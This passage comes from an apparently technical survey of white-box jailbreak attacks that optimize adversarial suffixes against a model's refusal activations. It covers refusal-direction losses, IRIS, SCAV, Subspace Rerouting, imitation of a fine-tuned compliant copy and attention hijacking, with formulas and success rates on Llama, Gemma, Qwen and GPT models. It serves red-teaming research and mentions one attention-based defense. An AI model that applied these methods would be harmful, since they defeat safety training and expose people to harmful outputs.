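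Suppose activations have only two dimensions, the refusal direction is $(1,0)$, and the current suffix gives the activation $(3,4)$. One token swap would change it to $(1,6)$ and another to $(-2,1)$.

| Activation | Squared loss | Signed loss | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,4)$, before the swap | 9 | 3 | 0.60 |
| $(1,6)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| $(-2,1)$ | 4 | −2 | −0.89 |

With the squared loss, GCG takes the swap to $(1,6)$. With the signed or cosine loss it takes the swap to $(-2,1)$.

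The squared and signed losses disagree here only because GCG checks its candidates by running the model. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla(\hat r^\top h)^2 = 2\,(\hat r^\top h)\,\nabla(\hat r^\top h),$$

so as long as the projection is positive, the two gradients rank all replacement tokens in the same order and produce the same shortlist. Once the projection turns negative, the squared loss reverses the order and pulls the activation back toward zero. If the loss covers several layers or positions, the squared version also gives more weight to those with large projections.

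The squared loss is the closest match to directional ablation, since both drive the projection onto $\hat r$ toward zero. Zero is the right target only if refusal stops there, which the difference of means doesn't establish. It gives the gap between the average projections of harmful and harmless requests, but not where either average lies. If harmful requests averaged 2 and harmless ones −1, the squared loss would penalize an activation whose projection equaled the harmless average.

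The signed loss keeps improving as the activation moves further, so a search can push the activation to values that no normal prompt produces, and the model may then write nonsense. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) has some data on overshooting, from editing activations directly. Subtracting the refusal vector from Gemma-2-2B's activations at four layers made the model comply with 11 of 22 harmful requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. Subtracting twice the vector reduced this to 9, which is consistent with overshooting but far too small a drop to prove it.

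Winninger and colleagues avoid both assumptions by letting the attacker choose the target. If $h_*$ is the activation without the suffix, their main term is

$$\big((1+a)\,\hat r^\top h_* - \hat r^\top h\big)^2.$$

With $a=-1$ this is the squared loss. With $a=-2$ the target is the original projection with its sign flipped, which is −3 in the example. The search would therefore accept the swap to $(-2,1)$, but moving the projection below −3 would not reduce the loss further. Another term penalizes changes in all other directions, which should preserve the rest of the request's meaning, but it contributed little in the experiments.

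The paper also tests a loss based on a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations. The probe's accuracy was above 95% from the third layer on. Its weights were nearly parallel to $\hat r$, with almost no offset, so the probe and the refusal direction measure nearly the same thing. The loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ has to be the probability of "harmful" for the formula to make sense, although the paper's text defines it the other way round. This loss behaves like a signed loss while the activation is on the harmful side. It levels off once the activation is well into the harmless side, so pushing the activation to an extreme value reduces the loss very little.

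The cosine loss, unlike the others, ignores the activation's length. Changing an activation from $(3,4)$ to $(3,40)$ would lower the cosine from 0.60 to 0.07 while leaving the projection onto the refusal direction at 3. This may still be real suppression, because each layer rescales an activation to a standard size before using it. The layer therefore receives the direction's share of the activation, which is what the cosine measures. Activations also tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so late layers can dominate a plain sum over all layers, whereas the cosine treats them equally. According to Akar, the code that Winninger and colleagues released uses a version of this loss with a chosen target for the cosine at each layer.

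### IRIS

Huang and colleagues combine the squared loss with token forcing. For a request $q$ and a suffix $x$, the IRIS loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}}(x) = -(1-\beta)\,\log p(y \mid q, x) \;+\; \beta \sum_{h\in H(q,x)} (\hat r^\top h)^2.$$

The first term is the usual token-forcing loss, but the target $y$ is not a stock opening like "Sure, here is". The attacker instead uses the same model's reply to the harmful request with the refusal direction ablated. This target is in the model's own style and answers the particular request, which addresses the complaint that stock targets are often openings the model would hardly ever write. However, the attacker already has a harmful answer before the search begins, so the suffix is useful only for testing the unedited model or attacking other models.

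The second term sums the squared projections onto $\hat r$ of the activations in $H(q,x)$, which are those at the last token of the prompt in every layer. The loss uses the same $\hat r$ for all layers, as in directional ablation. The weight $\beta$ ranges from 0, which leaves only token forcing, to 1, which leaves only the refusal term.

In the white-box test, Huang and colleagues optimized a separate 20-token suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, with 500 steps of GCG and Llama Guard 2 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B, IRIS succeeded on 58% of the requests and plain GCG on 2%. SCAV, an earlier attack that uses a classifier on the activations, reached 4%. The IRIS suffixes also worked on other open models, with success rates of 82% on Vicuna and 90% on each of two versions of Mistral, but only 8% on Llama-2. Plain GCG suffixes had transfer rates of 8%, 12% and 44% on Vicuna and the two Mistrals,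 though two tables in the paper disagree about which figure belongs to which model.

They also took the suffix that worked best on the original 50 requests and tested it on 50 new ones, using commercial models that were not used in the search. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that starts from a handwritten jailbreak. OpenAI has since replaced the commercial models, but the comparison is still useful because it changes the loss while keeping the optimizer fixed.

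| ASR on new requests | GCG | IRIS with GCG | AutoDAN | IRIS with AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |

IRIS improved both optimizers on every model. SCAV, which also uses AutoDAN, was close to IRIS on GPT-4 (54%) but did worse on the other three. Suffixes from IRIS also jailbroke some models protected by circuit breakers.

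Huang and colleagues think that Llama Guard 2 undercounts IRIS's successes, partly because some suffixes make the model answer in another language, where the judge misses harmful content. But it can also count unsafe replies that don't fulfill the request. For example, one reply they print as a success presents the requested malware as a concept for a futuristic scenario. However, in a separate transfer test on HarmBench requests, IRIS had a higher ASR on GPT-4o under the stricter HarmBench classifier (56%) than under Llama Guard (44%), so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the large gains.

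### Which part of IRIS does the work?

IRIS changes two parts of GCG, the target reply and the refusal term. Huang and colleagues varied them separately on Llama-3 but report few numbers.

They tried the loss with each of the two layers whose directions worked best for directional ablation. Layer 10 gave the better suffixes, but they don't report by how much.

The paper tests the weight $\beta$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The highest attack success rate was 56%, at $\beta$ = 0.75, compared with 50% at 0.5. On 50 requests this is a difference of three successes, which could easily be chance. The pseudocode in the appendix sets $\beta$ to 1, which would remove the target reply from the printed formula. The accompanying text describes adding the refusal term to the ordinary loss, so the code probably weights the terms differently from the formula.

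Replacing the target written by the ablated model with the stock "Sure, here is" lowered the attack success rate from 58% to 50%. It isn't clear whether the 50% version also used a different $\beta$. If it did, the ablated model's target might account for as little as two points of the gain.

The run with $\beta=0$ would be the most informative because it has the improved target but no refusal term. Huang and colleagues list it among the settings they tried, but don't report its result in the main text or the appendix. The closest substitute is the version that combines the refusal term with the stock target. It succeeded on 25 requests (50%), while plain GCG, which has a stock target and no refusal term, succeeded on one (2%). That difference is far larger than chance would explain, so the refusal term clearly helps a lot when the target is poor.

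The refusal term might help much less when the target is good, because its benefit may largely overlap with that of a better target. Zhu and colleagues chose better target openings for each request, which gave GCG a similar gain on Llama-3 without any activation loss, though they used different requests and a different judge. The missing run would have settled whether the benefits overlap for IRIS. The run with $\beta=1$, for which there is also no figure, would have shown whether the refusal term works without a target.

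The appendix also describes a variant that replaces the refusal direction with individual features. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features that are easier to interpret. The attacker finds the features most active on harmful requests, leaves out those also active on successful jailbreaks or related harmless requests, and penalizes the rest. This had a 16% success rate on Llama-3. Using the features to sharpen the refusal vector, with the stock target, gave 30%, compared with 50% for the plain difference of means, but the resulting suffixes transferred to Llama-2 more often (32% against 8%).

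### Removing the target altogether

Cakar and colleagues tested the refusal term alone. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues published for this model, taken from layer 14 at the last token. For each of five losses, they ran 200 steps of GCG to find one universal suffix. Four of the losses average the squared projection over different layers and positions: layer 14 at the last token, layer 14 at all tokens, all layers at the last token, and all layers at all tokens. The fifth uses the signed projection at layer 14 and the last token. They tested each suffix on held-out harmful requests and scored the replies in three ways.

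| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain GCG | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Squared, all layers, last token | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Squared, layer 14, all tokens | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Signed, layer 14, last token | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Squared, layer 14, last token | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Squared, all layers, all tokens | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
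| Directional ablation | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The widest loss scores almost as high as directional ablation when success is measured by the absence of refusal phrases, but far lower when it is measured by the HarmBench classifier. The phrase-based score overstates the attack's success, because it was already 0.39 with no suffix. The other two judges rated none of the replies without a suffix as harmful, so the phrase list must have missed many ordinary refusals.

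The squared and signed losses performed almost the same on the stricter judges. At the same layer and token, they scored 0.04 and 0.03 on HarmBench, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

Cakar and colleagues report that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it in one place, and conclude that the model's representation of refusal is spread over many layers and tokens. *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, an earlier workshop abstract of the same work, reports instead that suppression at a single layer and position worked better, and presents this as evidence that refusal is localized. The two abstracts are otherwise almost identical.

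The published scores can't support either view. The widest loss ranks first when judged by refusal phrases or Llama Guard, while the single-location loss ranks first under HarmBench, and the gaps under Llama Guard and HarmBench are only three percentage points. More importantly, each row of the table depends on one suffix, and GCG suffixes vary so much from run to run that another run could well reverse the order. Fixing this would take many suffixes per loss, since testing the same suffix on more requests would not help.

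Even a reliable difference between the losses would be weak evidence about where refusal is located. Cakar and colleagues raise the possibility that a wider loss is simply easier to minimize. The terms for the request's own tokens also stay constant throughout the search, because those tokens come before the suffix, so the wider loss has fewer terms that the search can change than it appears to. Using the layer-14 direction at every layer also assumes that it means the same thing throughout the network.

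The large gap between the suffixes and directional ablation could have two causes. The 200 steps may have been too few to bring the projections close to zero. Or low projections in the prompt may not be enough, because with a suffix the model can return to refusing once it starts writing, whereas directional ablation also edits every token of the reply. The projections that the finished suffixes reached would help distinguish between these causes, but the paper reports only the success rates.

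The same paper introduces Soft-GCG, a faster optimizer that represents each suffix token as a probability distribution over the vocabulary and gradually sharpens it to a single token. It took 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG. Cakar and colleagues say that larger models resist both suffix attacks and activation-based attacks, but they ran the activation losses only on Llama-2-7B. Their evidence about model size comes from Soft-GCG, which uses a target string. Its phrase-matching score on Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 0.58 at one billion parameters to zero at 12 billion.

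### Replies that neither refuse nor answer

Suffixes optimized with the cosine loss can also prevent refusal phrases without getting the model to answer the request. Akar optimized a separate suffix for each of 22 harmful requests on Gemma-2-2B, using 250 steps. None of the replies contained a refusal phrase, but the HarmBench classifier counted only one as a success. Applying the loss to all the template tokens after the request, instead of just the last one, produced five successes, again with no refusal phrases. Editing the activations directly produced 11 successes, although two replies still contained refusal phrases in its best run.

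The choice of judge probably also explains why reported success rates for the original attack differ. Winninger and colleagues reported rates of 80–95% on small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using a word list, a language-model judge and some manual checking. Akar rescored the replies they published with the HarmBench classifier and got much lower rates.

These empty successes probably occur because the loss doesn't specify the request. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so a suffix can lower the projection by making the request look harmless. Winninger and colleagues found that many of the suffixes their probe loss produced for bomb-making requests led the model to talk about bombs and then write a Python class named "Bomb". They attribute this to the probe's training data, which was mostly about hacking. But a shift of attention from the request to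 the suffix, as in Qwen-1.8B, could have the same effect with any data, because a model that uses less information from the request is less likely to refuse it and also less likely to answer it.

IRIS may do so much better than the refusal term alone because its target reply ties the search to the original request. The experiments can't confirm this because they also differ in other ways, including the model, the number of steps, the judge, and whether each request gets its own suffix. Another remedy is to compute the direction from examples in which the request stays the same and only the model's response changes. Huang and colleagues tried this by comparing harmful requests alone with the same requests followed by successful suffixes, but they don't report whether the resulting direction made a better loss.

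## Losses that match the activations of compliance

Prompts optimized with a loss on the refusal direction often produce replies that neither refuse nor answer. Another approach is to search for a prompt that produces the activations of a model that is answering. The attacker can take these target activations from harmless requests, which the model already answers, or from a copy of the model that answers harmful ones.

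### Moving toward harmless prompts

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, used harmless requests. They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the last layer's activation at the last token. They then applied principal component analysis, which here keeps only the two dimensions in which the activations vary most. The acceptance direction $e_a$ is the unit vector in this plane from the center of the harmful prompts to the center of the harmless ones. Starting from a prompt $x_0$, the attack maximizes

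$$\big[g(h(x)) - g(h(x_0))\big]^\top e_a,$$

where $h$ gives the activation and $g$ reduces it to two dimensions. With this objective, GCG's ASR on Llama-2-13B rose from 26% to 62%.

The reduction $g$ is linear, apart from a constant that cancels in the subtraction. The objective is therefore a projection onto one fixed direction, like the signed refusal loss but with the opposite sign. Moving toward acceptance differs from moving away from refusal only if the target specifies more about the activation than a single direction.

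Lin and colleagues also measured how far existing attacks move a prompt along the acceptance direction. On Llama-2-7B, the plain harmful requests were on average 85 units from the center of the harmless prompts. Failed GCG prompts were 73 units away and successful ones 46, so the successful prompts had covered about half the distance. For PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, failed prompts were 38 units away and successful ones 29. Even the failed PAIR prompts were closer to the harmless prompts than the successful GCG prompts were. A rewritten request can easily look harmless because the rewriting removed the harmful content, and the model's reply is then of no use to the attacker.

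Lin and colleagues ran into this problem when long optimization tended to produce replies on other subjects. To address it, they checked the reply at every step and stopped as soon as the HarmBench classifier accepted it. The classifier therefore checks what the loss does not measure, and each step gives the attack another chance to succeed.

### Imitating a copy that complies

Thompson and Sklar take their target activations from a model that answers the harmful request. They call their objective a distillation loss, after the practice of training a student model to imitate a teacher. Their attack keeps the victim model's weights fixed and changes only the prompt to make the victim imitate the teacher.

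1. Make the teacher. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the victim on 2,500 harmful examples, using LoRA, a cheap method that trains small additions to the weights.
2. Generate a reply. The copy receives the plain request and writes the first $K$ tokens of an answer, $t_1, \dots, t_K$.
3. Run both models on this reply. The copy reads it after the plain request $q$, and the victim reads it after the attack prompt $x$, which contains the request and the adversarial text.
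4. Measure the squared distance between their residual streams at one layer $\ell$, averaged over the reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\lVert h^{(\ell)}_{\text{victim}}(x, t_{1:i-1}) - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{copy}}(q, t_{1:i-1})\big\rVert^2.$$

The attacker then searches for a prompt that lowers this distance. The full loss also includes token forcing for the start of the reply and a penalty for text to which language models assign low probability. The copy never receives the adversarial text, so its activations don't change during the search, and the attacker can compute them once and store them.

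This target is much more specific than a harmless prompt. It describes a model partway through answering this particular request, so making the request look like a different one should not help match it. It also extends past the opening words, which matters because Llama-2 often starts refusing again after them. However, the loss again depends on one particular reply.

Thompson and Sklar match activations at layer 20 but fine-tune the copy only up to layer 4. They don't explain this choice, but there are two likely reasons.

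The layers between 4 and 20 have the same weights in both models, so the victim would compute the same activations as the copy at layer 20 if it had the same activations at layer 4. If fine-tuning had changed these layers too, the copy might write something into its residual stream that the victim's weights never produce, and then no prompt could bring the distance between the two models' activations near zero.

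The other reason is that the layers above 20 stay the same in the copy and the victim. If fine-tuning had changed only those layers, the copy's activations at layer 20 would be identical to those of a model about to refuse, and its later layers would turn them into an answer. A victim that matched those activations perfectly would still refuse. Because all the changes are at or below layer 4, whatever makes the copy comply must already be present in its activations at layer 20, and the victim's later layers can use it in the same way.

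Matching the activations doesn't quite guarantee the same reply. The later layers also attend to the prompt, where the two models have different text and the loss doesn't constrain the activations.

### Which version reached 96%

Thompson and Sklar developed a second version that compares the two models' output probabilities. Here they fine-tune all layers of the copy, since the comparison comes after the last one. The loss at each position is the cross-entropy

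$$-\sum_{v} p_{\text{copy}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{victim}}(v),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is lowest when the victim gives every token the same probability as the copy does.

Suppose the copy gives "Here" a probability of 0.7 and "Step" 0.3. If the victim gives them the same probabilities, the cross-entropy is 0.61, and if it gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the cross-entropy is 0.93. Token forcing with the target "Here" would reverse the ranking, with losses of 0.36 and 0.05. The cross-entropy is thus lower when the victim has the copy's range of possible answers, and it depends less on a single fixed wording.

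The paper's main success rates are 96% on Llama-2-7B and 93% on Llama-3-8B for AdvBench's 520 requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. According to the settings in the appendix, these runs all used output probabilities, as did the universal prompt, which reached 90% on Llama-2. The appendix lists activation matching only for two sets of example prompts against Llama-2 and gives no success rate for them. The 96% rate is therefore evidence that imitating a compliant copy works, but it doesn't test imitation through activations.

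The paper compares the 96% with 56% for GCG, but this comparison also doesn't show how much the imitation contributes, because the paper's search can also insert and delete tokens, lengthen the prompt and, in some experiments, place text before the request. These runs also forced the first six tokens of the reply, while the activation-matching examples forced only one. Thompson and Sklar also mention that models with circuit breakers did not resist their techniques in early experiments.

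### Crossing a probe's boundary

The target can also be a whole region of possible activations. In Subspace Rerouting, Winninger and colleagues choose layers $1, \dots, K$ to target and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, d_k(h_k, E_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the activation at the $k$-th chosen layer, $E_k$ the target region, $d_k$ a measure of how far the activation is from it, and $\alpha_k$ a weight. Their most successful version uses the linear probes described earlier and tries to move the last token's activation to the side that the probe labels harmless. They call these regions subspaces, although a linear probe really divides the activation space into two halves. A target region gives the search more freedom than a target vector, since any activation well inside it will do.

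The program runs the model only as far as the last targeted layer, computes the gradient there, and tries token swaps much as GCG does. It also keeps a pool of candidates, and when progress stops it sets the best one aside and continues from another. The pool is also useful because the candidate with the lowest loss may not work. In one 16-second run, 92 of 160 candidates got the model to answer, but the one with the lowest loss (0.076) failed, and the best reply came from a candidate with a loss of 0.11. The attacker therefore has to test several candidates on the full model.

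The attack's success depends heavily on which layers it targets. Winninger and colleagues tried suffixes of only three tokens on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Targeting layer 5 alone never worked. The probe at layer 5 labeled the activation harmless, but later layers moved it back to the harmful side and the model refused. Targeting layers 5 and 14 worked in 54% of attempts, and targeting layers 5, 10 and 14 worked every time. They didn't test layer 14 alone, so we can't tell whether the attack needs to target several layers or just a late one.

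The table below gives the results for longer suffixes. The steering version uses the refusal direction with a chosen target value, and the attention version is meant to weaken the output of four attention heads.

| Model | Probe | Steering | Attention | GCG | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
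| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 0% |

Several of these figures are not comparable. The attention results for the Llama and Gemma models count an attack as successful if any of several attempts worked. GCG's 53% on Gemma likewise counts success in any of ten attempts, and its success rate for a single attempt was 20%. On Qwen, targeting almost any head in the last layers worked about as well as targeting the chosen ones, so Winninger and colleagues discard that result. All the rates also come from the lenient judging described earlier.

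The gap between probes and steering is odd because the two use almost the same direction. Winninger and colleagues suspect a poor choice of loss. The reason may be that the steering loss requires a particular projection, which a short suffix may not be able to produce, whereas the probe loss is nearly satisfied anywhere well past the boundary.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the attack took about 20 seconds to produce a jailbreak with probes, while one GCG attempt took 94 minutes. (The paper's timing table lists GCG at 5,610 minutes, which must be seconds.) The attack is faster partly because it stops the computation early. A shorter suffix may also help, since GCG had 25 to 35 tokens to optimize.

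Suffixes transferred poorly between models. Those made for one model worked on another at most 16% of the time, excluding Qwen, which answers some of the requests with no suffix. Longer suffixes also tended to make the model change the subject. Llama answered nearly all the bomb-making requests with recipes for cakes that offered an "explosion" of flavors. This is a natural result of the target, because a request for a cake recipe is well inside the harmless region.

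### A prompt compared with an edit

Winninger and colleagues also compared their suffixes with direct edits to the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. Both targeted layers 5, 8, 10 and 14. After each edit, the activations moved back toward the refusal direction in the following layers. With the suffixes, the activations kept pointing away from refusal through the whole model, including the layers the loss did not cover. They also stayed closer to the activations of ordinary harmful prompts than the edited activations did, particularly in the later layers.

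The author's informal account of *Subspace Rerouting* suggests that edits create activations that no prompt can produce, and that later layers pull these back toward normal values. A simpler explanation is that the edits act at only four layers, so the other layers can write the refusal component back, while a suffix stays in the prompt, where every layer can read it. The comparison also favors the suffixes because it includes only successful ones, and because their target was a larger shift than the edits made, which the author calls "slight cheating". Still, it shows that a prompt can sometimes keep activations on the harmless side more steadily than an edit at a few layers.

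### SCAV

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, use a similar classifier for both edits and prompts. Their method, SCAV, fits a logistic regression to the activations of 140 harmful and 140 harmless instructions. For an activation $h$, the estimated probability that the model regards the instruction as harmful is

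$$P_m(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and offset. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, accuracy passed 95% at about the tenth layer. It was much lower on Alpaca, a model without safety training, which suggests that the classifier detects more than differences in topic.

For a direct edit, the best change has an exact formula. Xu and colleagues look for the smallest change that brings $P_m$ down to 0.01%, which means lowering $w^\top h + b$ to about −9.2. The shortest way there is straight along $w$, so the edit is

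$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{-9.2 - b - w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The attack edits activations at every layer where the classifier is accurate and $P_m$ is still too high. The paper calls this an embedding-level attack, but it differs from an embedding-space attack because it changes activations inside the model. The 99% average success rate in the abstract is for these edits, as measured by phrase matching.

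For prompts, Xu and colleagues minimize a product,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCAV}}(x) = P_m(h_x)\,\lVert h_x - h_q\rVert,$$

where $h_x$ is the last layer's activation for the attack prompt and $h_q$ the one for the plain request. The first factor moves the activation to the harmless side, and the second keeps it near the original, which should preserve the request's meaning. Multiplying them avoids having to choose a weight for each, because halving either factor halves the loss. However, the product is also zero when the activation hasn't moved at all, so in theory a prompt that does nothing is optimal. This is probably harmless in practice, because Xu and colleagues search with AutoDAN, whose starting prompt already moves the activation.

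The table below shows how often GPT-4 rated the reply useful enough to act on immediately. Each column covers 50 harmful requests from one of two lists, AdvBench or StrongREJECT.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | Llama-2-7B, StrongREJECT | Llama-2-13B, AdvBench | Llama-2-13B, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 10% | 16% | 10% | 16% |
| AutoDAN | 14% | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| SCAV prompts | 44% | 40% | 28% | 46% |
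| SCAV edits | 92% | 96% | 96% | 98% |

AutoDAN and the SCAV prompts use the same search, so the difference in their results comes mainly from the loss. This difference is large under a judge that requires a useful answer. SCAV's second factor may have helped, since losses that only suppress refusal often lead to empty replies.

The prompts are still far less effective than the edits. On Llama-2-7B, Xu and colleagues report an average $P_m$ of about 0.01% for the edits and 70% for AutoDAN's prompts, but they give no figure for SCAV's own prompts. It is therefore unclear whether the search failed to reach the harmless side or reached it without getting the model to answer.

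Prompts made on Llama-2-13B also worked on GPT-4, where the judge rated 60% of the AdvBench replies as useful, compared with 24% for AutoDAN. The same table lists only 48% of these replies as relevant to the request, which is hard to reconcile with 60% being useful. Another table in the paper lists 66% as relevant, so the 48% may be a misprint.

SCAV's prompts target only the last layer, but targeting a middle or late layer instead worked about as well. Subspace Rerouting failed at layer 5, but that layer comes early in the model, and later layers can undo what happens there. Xu and colleagues saw the same recovery after an edit at layer 10 alone, when $P_m$ rose again in the following layers. After edits at layers 10 to 13, it stayed low.

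### Attention as a target

An attack can also target the attention that produces these activations. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimized on a single request. They tested each suffix on 741 harmful instructions, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts.

The researchers first looked for how a suffix affects the reply. In a sample of 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all failed when the researchers stopped the template tokens that follow the user's message from attending to the suffix. Stopping the reply's opening words from attending to the suffix made an attack fail only occasionally. The template tokens mattered even when the researchers wrote the agreeable opening themselves, so the suffix does more than make the reply open with a word like "Sure".

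They also tried the reverse, copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones on the same instruction, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. Most of the suffix's effect therefore passes through a few positions just before the reply, which supports the common choice of the last prompt token for an activation loss.

To measure the suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output $y$ at the last template token into the parts that come from different groups of tokens. If $y_T$ is the part from group $T$, its dominance score is

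$$D_T = \frac{y_T^\top y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all groups add up to one. For example, if the suffix contributes $(3,0)$ and the request $(1,1)$, the total is $(4,1)$, and the scores are $12/17 \approx 0.71$ and $5/17 \approx 0.29$.

GCG suffixes had scores about 1.5 times those of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's share almost disappeared in the later layers. The paper calls this hijacking. At layer 20, suffixes with higher scores tended to work on more instructions (a rank correlation of 0.55). The relationship held even among prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. This is much stronger evidence for the shift of attention than earlier work, which found it with one suffix on Qwen-1.8B.

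A model can answer a request even when the last prompt token attends little to it, probably because the reply's tokens can still attend to the request directly. If the template tokens largely determine whether the model refuses, a suffix can prevent refusal by controlling their activations without stopping the reply from using the request.

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned the finding into an attack by adding a term to token forcing:

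$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}} - \alpha \sum_{\ell,\,h}\;\sum_{i\in\text{suffix}}\;\sum_{j\in\text{template}} A^{(\ell,h)}_{j,i}.$$

Here $A^{(\ell,h)}_{j,i}$ is the attention from template token $j$ to suffix token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The sum omits the first and last tenth of the layers. The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, but minimizing that loss would reduce attention to the suffix, so the sign must be a misprint.

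Without extra computation, the new term raised the average share of instructions on which a suffix worked from 11% to 21% on Gemma-2-2B, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In eight of nine comparisons, at least one of ten such suffixes did better than a single suffix that GCG optimized on all ten requests together, using the same total computation as the ten. On Gemma, however, only 6% of the suffixes did better, so an attacker would have to test them to find the good ones.

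The attention version of Subspace Rerouting did much worse, scoring 14% to 34% on the three models where the result is meaningful. It targets four heads and has no target string, while Ben-Tov and colleagues use nearly every layer and keep token forcing. More attention to the suffix may help an attack that already has a target reply, but may not be enough to produce an answer by itself.

The same mechanism can also be used for defense. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. This lowered the success rate of a set of GCG prompts from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on general benchmarks fell by about two percentage points or less. The suffixes came from attacks on the undefended models, so these figures are weak evidence of how the defense would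 perform against an attacker who optimizes against it.

### What the attacker has to prepare

All these attacks need the victim's weights, but they differ in what else the attacker must have before the search begins.

| Method | Preparation | Target | Needs reply text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching (Thompson and Sklar) | Copy of the model with fine-tuned early layers | The copy's activations during an answer | Yes |
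| Probe version of Subspace Rerouting (Winninger and colleagues) | 60 pairs of prompts and a probe for each targeted layer | Harmless side of the probes | No |
| SCAV (Xu and colleagues) | 280 labeled instructions and a classifier | Harmless side, close to the original activation | No |
| Attention term (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | None beyond GCG's target string | More attention to the suffix | Yes |

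Making the compliant copy takes the most work and, as with IRIS, gives the attacker a harmful answer before the search begins. Thompson and Sklar point out that developers may already have a version of their model without safety training. That version would suit the loss on output probabilities, but activation matching seems to work because the copy shares some layers with the victim, and a version without safety training probably differs in every layer.

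Probes take much less computing time. Winninger and colleagues trained theirs in about 15 minutes and could reuse them for every request. SCAV needs very little data, at least for edits, where five pairs of instructions were enough for a success rate near 100% by phrase matching. With one pair, its classifier for layer 15 was already 92% to 98% accurate. An attacker can also build a direction without contrasting prompts, using the model's output weights for words such as "I" and "Sure". But this method again depends on particular output words, and it suits only models that begin their refusals predictably.

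A probe may be easy to train partly because, like the refusal direction, it picks up the topic of a request as well as its harmfulness. To reduce this problem, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, pair each refused request with a jailbroken version that the model answers, much as Huang and colleagues did with suffixes. Their attack edits the model's weights, but such pairs could also supply a target for a prompt attack. However, the two versions differ in the jailbreak text, so a probe might learn to recognize jailbreaks instead of compliance. A fine-tuned copy of the model avoids both problems because it complies with the same plain request that the original refuses.

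## Whether activation losses make attacks stronger

Most of these attacks beat plain GCG in their own papers, but many of them also changed the target reply, the search or the number of attempts. The argument that the activation loss itself should help depends on four premises:

1. The activations in the loss cause refusal.
2. A prompt can move them as a direct edit can.
3. Once they have moved, the model gives the harmful answer.
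4. The new loss is easier to minimize than token forcing.

If an attack keeps its target string and only adds an activation term, a weaker form of premise 3 is enough, because the target helps keep the reply relevant to the request. The other three premises must still hold.

### Suffixes that push away from refusal

Directional ablation shows that the refusal direction affects refusal when someone edits the model. It doesn't follow that successful suffixes work by suppressing it. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this on four open models. For each of 100 harmful requests they ran GCG with 100 random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for. For a request $q$ and a suffix $x$, they measured two changes in the activation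 at the end of the prompt:

$$\text{push} = r^\top h(q) - r^\top h(q,x), \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \big\lVert (I-\hat r\hat r^\top)\,\big(h(q,x)-h(q)\big)\big\rVert.$$

The push is how far the suffix moves the activation against the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation perpendicular to that direction. If the refusal direction is $(1,0)$, a suffix that changes the activation from $(3,4)$ to $(-2,1)$ has a push of 5 and an orthogonal shift of 3.

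Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict which suffixes work on which requests. The regression adjusts for some requests being easy to jailbreak and some suffixes working on almost anything. The table gives the change in the log-odds of success for a rise of one standard deviation in each measure.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
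| Projection of the plain request onto the refusal direction | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
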